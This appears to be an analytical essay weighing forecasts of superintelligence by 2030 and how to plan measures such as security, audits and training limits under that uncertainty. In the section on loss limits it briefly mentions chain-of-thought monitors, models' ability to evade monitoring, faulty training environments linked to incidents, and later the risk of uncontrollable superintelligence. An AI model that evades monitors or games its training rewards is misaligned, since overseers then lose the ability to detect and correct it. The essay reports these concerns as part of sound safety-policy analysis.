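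The expert panel's record makes its late dates less convincing. Its median expert expected AI to reach an 8-hour time horizon at 80% reliability in 2030, but Naam estimates that the best model of September 2026 had already reached 26.7 hours on METR's tasks.

Forecasters did better over 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

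Most of the worst misses came in 2026, and they are probably correlated. Todd says nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Everyone who did the same was wrong in the same direction on almost every question. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. His scoring is good evidence that cautious forecasters underestimate benchmark results and revenue. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI.

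### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 is unusually easy to check because it makes so many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 rather than 85%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

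The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication. At 90% of its pace, this would happen in spring 2028, and at 65%, in mid-2029, both before the deadline. But most of the graded predictions concern benchmarks, revenue and compute in the scenario's first year and a half. Its boldest claim, that AI takes over research and progress accelerates sharply, concerns 2027, and nobody can grade it yet. AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind in the gradings, though by METR's estimate it was five months ahead of the scenario in November.

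The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland changed their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The last row adds the change of about a year and a half described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
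| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The later dates of January 2026 were medians, whereas 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year (the mode). Newspapers compared the two and reported a retreat from a prediction of 2027. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a mode earlier than its median. Kokotajlo's median did move later in the months after the scenario came out, from 2028 to 2030.

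Kokotajlo says the slowdown in pretraining probably influenced his decision, in early 2025, to forecast a later date. OpenAI's loss record has since confirmed the slowdown and shows that it ended in February 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and his coauthors moved their dates earlier because time horizons were growing faster and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them. They moved their dates much further in November, after METR's report.

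A median that moves by years within months is a poor basis for planning around a particular year, even though it is good practice to change a forecast when evidence arrives. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder show the same uncertainty within a single team. In Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

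### Incentives, selection and copying

People on every side of this debate have incentives that could bias their forecasts. Company leaders raise money by promising fast progress. Safety campaigners get more attention if the danger seems near, and professional critics have reputations to protect. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

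But adjusting for such biases can go badly wrong. In 2021, Lifland assumed that people who choose to work on AI safety tend to expect AGI too soon. That helped keep his own median at 2060, and he has since moved it almost three decades earlier. Insiders who are biased may still have useful information. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some do expect it is therefore at least weak evidence in favour.

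Copying is a bigger problem for the forecasts of November 2026. Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all cite METR's report on Anthropic. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, helped Patel research and write his essay. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says hearing Christiano on Patel's podcast encouraged him to shorten his own forecast further.

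If n forecasts are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of c, averaging them is worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Their agreement should move a reader only slightly more than one careful forecast would.

### Putting the forecasts on the same scale

To compare these forecasts, first check how each one's milestone differs from superintelligence, and then whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown.

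| Forecast | Milestone | Allows for a slowdown? | What it implies for superintelligence by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | No | More than 33% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | No | Probably above 50% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Unclear | Perhaps around 50% |
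| Erdil, November 2026 | Software intelligence explosion within three years | Unclear | At least 10% to 20% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Human-level AI with a robot by November 2030 | Yes | Well below 50% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals, on sale | Yes | A few per cent |

The last column involves some guesswork. But the forecasts still differ more than tenfold after this adjustment, so an independent estimate is worth making before deciding how much to trust any of them.

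### A calculation in three stages

It is easier to judge each step towards superintelligence than the whole path at once. METR (2025) did something similar when it asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to more than triple in speed *if* AI matched top human researchers by 2027. For the 2030 deadline, three probabilities are enough:

- **p₁** is the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down.
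- **p₂** is the chance, given the first step, that superintelligence follows within two years.
- **p₃** is the chance, given the first two, that no deliberate delay pushes it past the deadline.

Multiplying them gives the probability of this path. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Case | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 29% |
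| Bullish | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 69% |

None of the inputs to the sceptical case is extreme. If AI has a 25% chance of automating its own research within about two years, and then a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence within two more, the overall probability is 10%.

The first input matters most. In the middle case, raising p₁ from 0.25 to 0.85 increases the result from 12% to 41%. Raising p₂ from 0.4 to 0.85 increases it from 19% to 41%, and raising p₃ from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it only from 29% to 34%. The third input matters least partly because its range here is narrow. If governments or companies agreed on a long pause and p₃ fell to 0.2, the middle case would drop to 7%.

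The stages also affect one another. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by 2028, progress has probably been fast, which makes a quick second step more likely. So p₂ should be estimated on the assumption that this has happened. Someone who gives the three cases equal weight should average the results, which gives 35%. Averaging the inputs first and then multiplying gives only 30%, because it ignores that fast first and second steps tend to occur together. On the other hand, fast progress could frighten governments into acting, which would lower p₃.

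The calculation leaves out two other paths. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2029 or 2030 and lead to superintelligence within months. It could also arrive in 2027, but superintelligence could take three years instead of two. For the first path, the middle case assumes a 15% chance of the late arrival and a 30% chance that superintelligence follows before the deadline. For the second, it assumes a 30% chance of the 2027 arrival and a 10% chance that superintelligence takes more than two years but still arrives in time. After multiplying by p₃, the two paths add 0.8 × (0.15 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 6 points, and raise the total from 29% to 35%. Without any deliberate delay, the total would be about 44%.

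### Choosing the inputs

A value of about 0.6 for p₁ fits the current evidence. In August, before METR's report, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's findings justify a higher number, but not one close to 1, because the main estimate covers a single company and AI still chooses and interprets experiments poorly in the tests that outsiders can see.

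The evidence for p₂ is weaker. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. A Superhuman AI Researcher comes after full coding automation, so their estimates imply a shorter time from there to superintelligence. But nobody has measured whether the returns to research are high enough for an explosion, and the definition of superintelligence covers many jobs in which success is hard to check. A value of 0.6 gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's view more weight than Erdil's but still allows for the possibility that they are wrong.

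I set p₃ at 0.8 because there is little agreement on stopping. Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until their security improves, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months, but he admits that few people share this view. Even if companies did pause for that long, there would often still be time to build superintelligent AI before the end of 2030.

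With these inputs, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is about 35%, or about 44% if nobody deliberately slows development. The outside forecasts aren't a strong reason to change that estimate. Christiano and Kokotajlo give higher probabilities, but they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. The expert panel gives a far lower probability, but it answered before the summer of 2026 and has badly underestimated recent progress. Someone who doubts that AI can learn research taste in the next two years could reasonably say 10%, and someone who trusts METR's report and expects a strong feedback loop could say 70%.

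## Plan without knowing how long scaling will last

Anyone who accepts a 35% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 also has to plan for the other 65%. Progress could speed up and bring superintelligence by 2028, continue at its recent pace and bring it around 2030, or stall for years because money, data or ideas run short. A good plan does reasonably well in all three cases. Whether that is possible depends largely on how long each measure takes to start working, known as its lead time.

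### Sorting measures

The judgements in this table are rough. The last two columns show whether a measure that starts now would help.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Reversible? | If superintelligence arrives in 2028 | If progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Months to two years | Moderate | Mostly | Helps | Helps |
| Safety research | Months to a decade | Low | Yes | Quick projects help | Helps |
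| Regulation | One to several years | Depends on the rules | With difficulty | Probably too late | Helps if the rules can change |
| Power plants | Three to five years | Very high | No | Too late | Other customers can buy the power |
| Career change | Weeks to six years | Mostly personal | Partly | Helps if the skills are ready | Helps if the skills are general |

Protecting models from theft is the easiest choice, because theft is harmful however long scaling lasts and a company can relax security that proves excessive. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the result of the whole training run for almost nothing.

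Some safety research, such as better ways to monitor today's models, could be useful within months, while a full theory of how to make superintelligence safe could take a decade. One reason to favour quick projects is that only people working now can help if superintelligence arrives in 2028, whereas many others will have had time to contribute if it arrives in 2045. But slow projects deserve some funding now too, because money spent in 2035 can't speed up a project that needed to begin in 2027.

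Regulation takes so long that governments have to start before the evidence is clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. By his account, AI has moved much faster, going in four years from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

A power plant that takes four years to build would open just before the 2030 deadline. It is a fairly safe investment even if scaling stops, because homes and factories can use the electricity. AI chips have fewer alternative uses and lose value quickly, so bad timing is more dangerous for AI companies. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic buys too little compute for a company whose chief executive expects "a country of geniuses in a data center"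 within a few years. Some caution makes sense even for a company that believes this forecast, because it may go bankrupt if it borrows heavily for a boom that comes a year late, whereas buying too little would only slow its growth.

A student considering a doctorate that runs from 2027 to 2032 faces a hard choice, because there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives well before they finish. A programme that leads to useful research in the first two years is a better choice than one that is useful only at the end. Spending retirement savings on the assumption that AI will make them unnecessary is much worse, because the saver can't get the money back if scaling stalls.

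### A break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs 1, takes two years to prepare, and averts a loss of 10 if superintelligence arrives after the measure is ready and by the end of 2030. If work starts now, the measure is ready at the end of 2028. Let q be the chance that superintelligence arrives in 2029 or 2030. The expected net benefit is

10q − 1

so the measure breaks even when q is 10%.

The 35% from the previous section is larger than q because it includes arrivals before the measure is ready. For illustration, divide it into 5% in 2027, 8% in 2028, and 11% each in 2029 and 2030. Then q is 22%, the total for 2029 and 2030, and the net benefit is 1.2. If the measure took three years, only an arrival in 2030 would count, and the net benefit would fall to 0.1. If the measure had only a 50% chance of working, the break-even probability would double to 20%.

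A more alarming forecast can weaken the case for a slow measure. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, but puts 50 of those points before 2029, has a q of only 20% and should look for faster measures.

Now suppose the planner waits a year for better evidence, such as whether Anthropic's capability scores keep accelerating. The measure would then be ready at the end of 2029. Assume that the evidence gives a warning before 80% of arrivals that the measure could help with, and a false alarm in 20% of all other cases. The planner starts work only after a warning. Compared with starting now:

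- There is no warning 73% of the time, which saves 0.73 in costs.
- The measure comes too late for an arrival in 2029, which loses 0.11 × 10, or 1.10.
- One in five arrivals in 2030 comes without a warning, which loses another 0.22.

Waiting is therefore worse by 0.59, and even perfect evidence would not make up for the lost year. With perfect evidence, the planner would pay only if superintelligence was certain to arrive in 2030. The expected benefit would be 0.11 × 9 = 0.99, which is still less than 1.2.

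A sceptic who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 10%, split over the four years as 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, could reasonably wait, because q is then 7% and starting now loses 0.3 on average. But many measures have a cheap first stage, such as drafting a law or designing a secure data centre. If the first year costs 0.2 and the second 0.8, the planner can start now and spend the other 0.8 only if a warning comes in the first year.

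| Choice | Net benefit at 35% by 2030 | Net benefit at 10% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and finish whatever happens | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| Wait a year, then start only after a warning | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Do the cheap stage now, then continue only after a warning | 1.29 | 0.17 |

Starting with the cheap stage is the best choice in both columns, so people who disagree about superintelligence could agree on it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for something like this. They called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Developing those tools would not commit anyone to using them.

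The figure of 10 is the weakest part of the calculation. With a loss of 100, the break-even probability falls to 1%, and even most sceptics would act. But a large enough loss can make almost any measure look justified, so the estimate of how likely the measure is to work deserves at least as much scrutiny as the forecast.

### Plans that depend on measurements

A plan can also tie an action to a measurement instead of a date. For example, a company could promise to hand its newest model to outside auditors as soon as AI makes its research three times as fast. Someone who thinks this speedup will never happen loses little by agreeing.

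The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to prepare the response. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold in a year. If a horizon of 1,000 hours were dangerous and the response took a year to prepare, preparation would have to start at about 100 hours. At the older doubling time of 7 months, it could start at about 300 hours.

Triggers also fail when the measurement stops working. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Compute thresholds have become outdated too. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only above 10^26 FLOP,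 so a similar trigger could miss these models, some of which were the most capable in the world when they came out. McCandlish's figure is at most a fiftieth of the earlier estimate for the industry's largest run, so either other companies' runs are much larger than Anthropic's or that estimate is too high.

### Limits based on loss

A limit on pretraining loss would at least take better methods into account, since they lower the loss without extra compute. Pachocki proposed such limits when he published OpenAI's loss record (main passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written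 reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once they reached the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

Pachocki says that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and that developers may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for limiting something as general as loss, because a test for a particular dangerous ability works only if someone has already thought of that ability.

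Kaplan's reply of 4 December lists three drawbacks of loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- **Companies could game it.** They could change their training so that the measured loss gets worse but the model does not, at almost no cost.
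- **It could make AI less safe.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned in its reply that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train. Lifting the limit could then make loss fall quickly as companies applied those methods all at once. If gw's account of February 2026 is right, OpenAI's loss fell so fast partly for this reason, because the company applied two years of research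 at once.

Larsen and colleagues consider a limit on loss worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing down. They suggest that a company could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. Ivanov's estimate that a limit would at most halve the pace also suggests that it would be a relatively weak measure.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. The two disagree more about which other measurements to include than about the principle, and those measurements have problems too. For example, the plausible range for METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up well-specified tasks is a factor of 1.3 to 3. A rule that applies as soon as *any* of several measurements crosses its threshold would be harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

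### Six weeks, 14 days and a year

Anthropic has already slowed down slightly. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to allow time to improve the security of Anthropic's model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

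The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such steps would delay its milestones. The first three estimates are from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using any new model for capabilities research | 2 weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
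| Wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

The first three are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Delaying a training run by six weeks sets progress back by only a few days because research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can use a better recipe. A waiting period slows the feedback loop and applies again to every new model. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies maintain them throughout the period of rapid progress, which one company's experiment does not guarantee.

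Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. The value of the delay depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. If the company's models are much harder to steal by January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if superintelligence arrives no later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could have a longer-lasting effect than the delay.

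### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

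1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

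The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for safety. The accord creates no legal requirements now but allows the measures to be made law later. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

None of the four layers limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can develop it. They would still help a plan based on measurements, because auditors already working inside a company could check whether it had crossed a threshold. Sam Altman has suggested discussing loss limits as part of the accord's work on standards, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The accord could lead to a limit, but only if competing companies agreed to it.

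### The risks of acting early and late

Early rules can be wrong in ways that are hard to correct. They may rest on a measure that soon becomes outdated, as compute thresholds have, or favour the companies that helped write them. In August 2026, large AI companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller companies were unhappy about its secrecy. Delaying AI also postpones its benefits, such as new medical treatments. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly for that reason and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

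Good design can reduce the danger of bad rules becoming permanent. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period without a new law. He also says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), so that states can go further. Both ideas only make rules easier to tighten. An expiry date would make them easier to loosen, because lawmakers would have to renew any rule they still wanted.

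Measures started late may not be ready in time. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model and varied how quickly AI learns to judge whether a good test result reflects real value. In the model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029 if this learning is slow and in June 2027 if it is fast. A measure that takes two years to prepare and is started in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028, two months before the later date but 18 months after the earlier one. Nobody can yet tell which assumption is right.

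Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown in the US alone would not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also proposes international action. An agreement would probably take longer to put in place than any other measure here, so even people who hope never to need one have good reason to begin talks now.

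Lifland and colleagues point out that US rules could also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The effect would be limited, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

The evidence justifies starting talks, audits and security work now. It supports an immediate and complete pause less strongly, because the drawbacks of a pause would begin at once and its success would depend on other countries. But someone who shares Lifland's view of how hard the safety problem is would put the loss far above 10, and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion about a pause.

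### Resilience instead of one forecast

Some preparations are useful whatever happens to scaling. Hospitals can practise working without their computers, software companies can fix security flaws faster, and governments can hire people who understand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, want policy to focus on this kind of resilience. They warn that policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence, such as allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI, could make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

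The break-even example shows the appeal of this approach. Suppose a general measure also costs 1 and averts a loss of only 3, but helps against any serious AI-assisted attack, which has a 60% chance of happening by 2030. Its net benefit is 0.6 × 3 − 1, or 0.8, whether or not superintelligence arrives. The two-year measure is worth 1.2 if the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 35%, but −0.3 if it is 10%. Someone who can't choose between those forecasts and gives them equal weight would value the two-year measure at 0.45, less than the general measure.

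Resilience can't replace every specialised measure. Backups and faster repairs limit the damage from attacks that people can contain and recover from, but they might do little against a superintelligence that people couldn't control. Preventing that loss of control depends on safety research, secure AI companies and a workable way to slow down, all of which take time to prepare.
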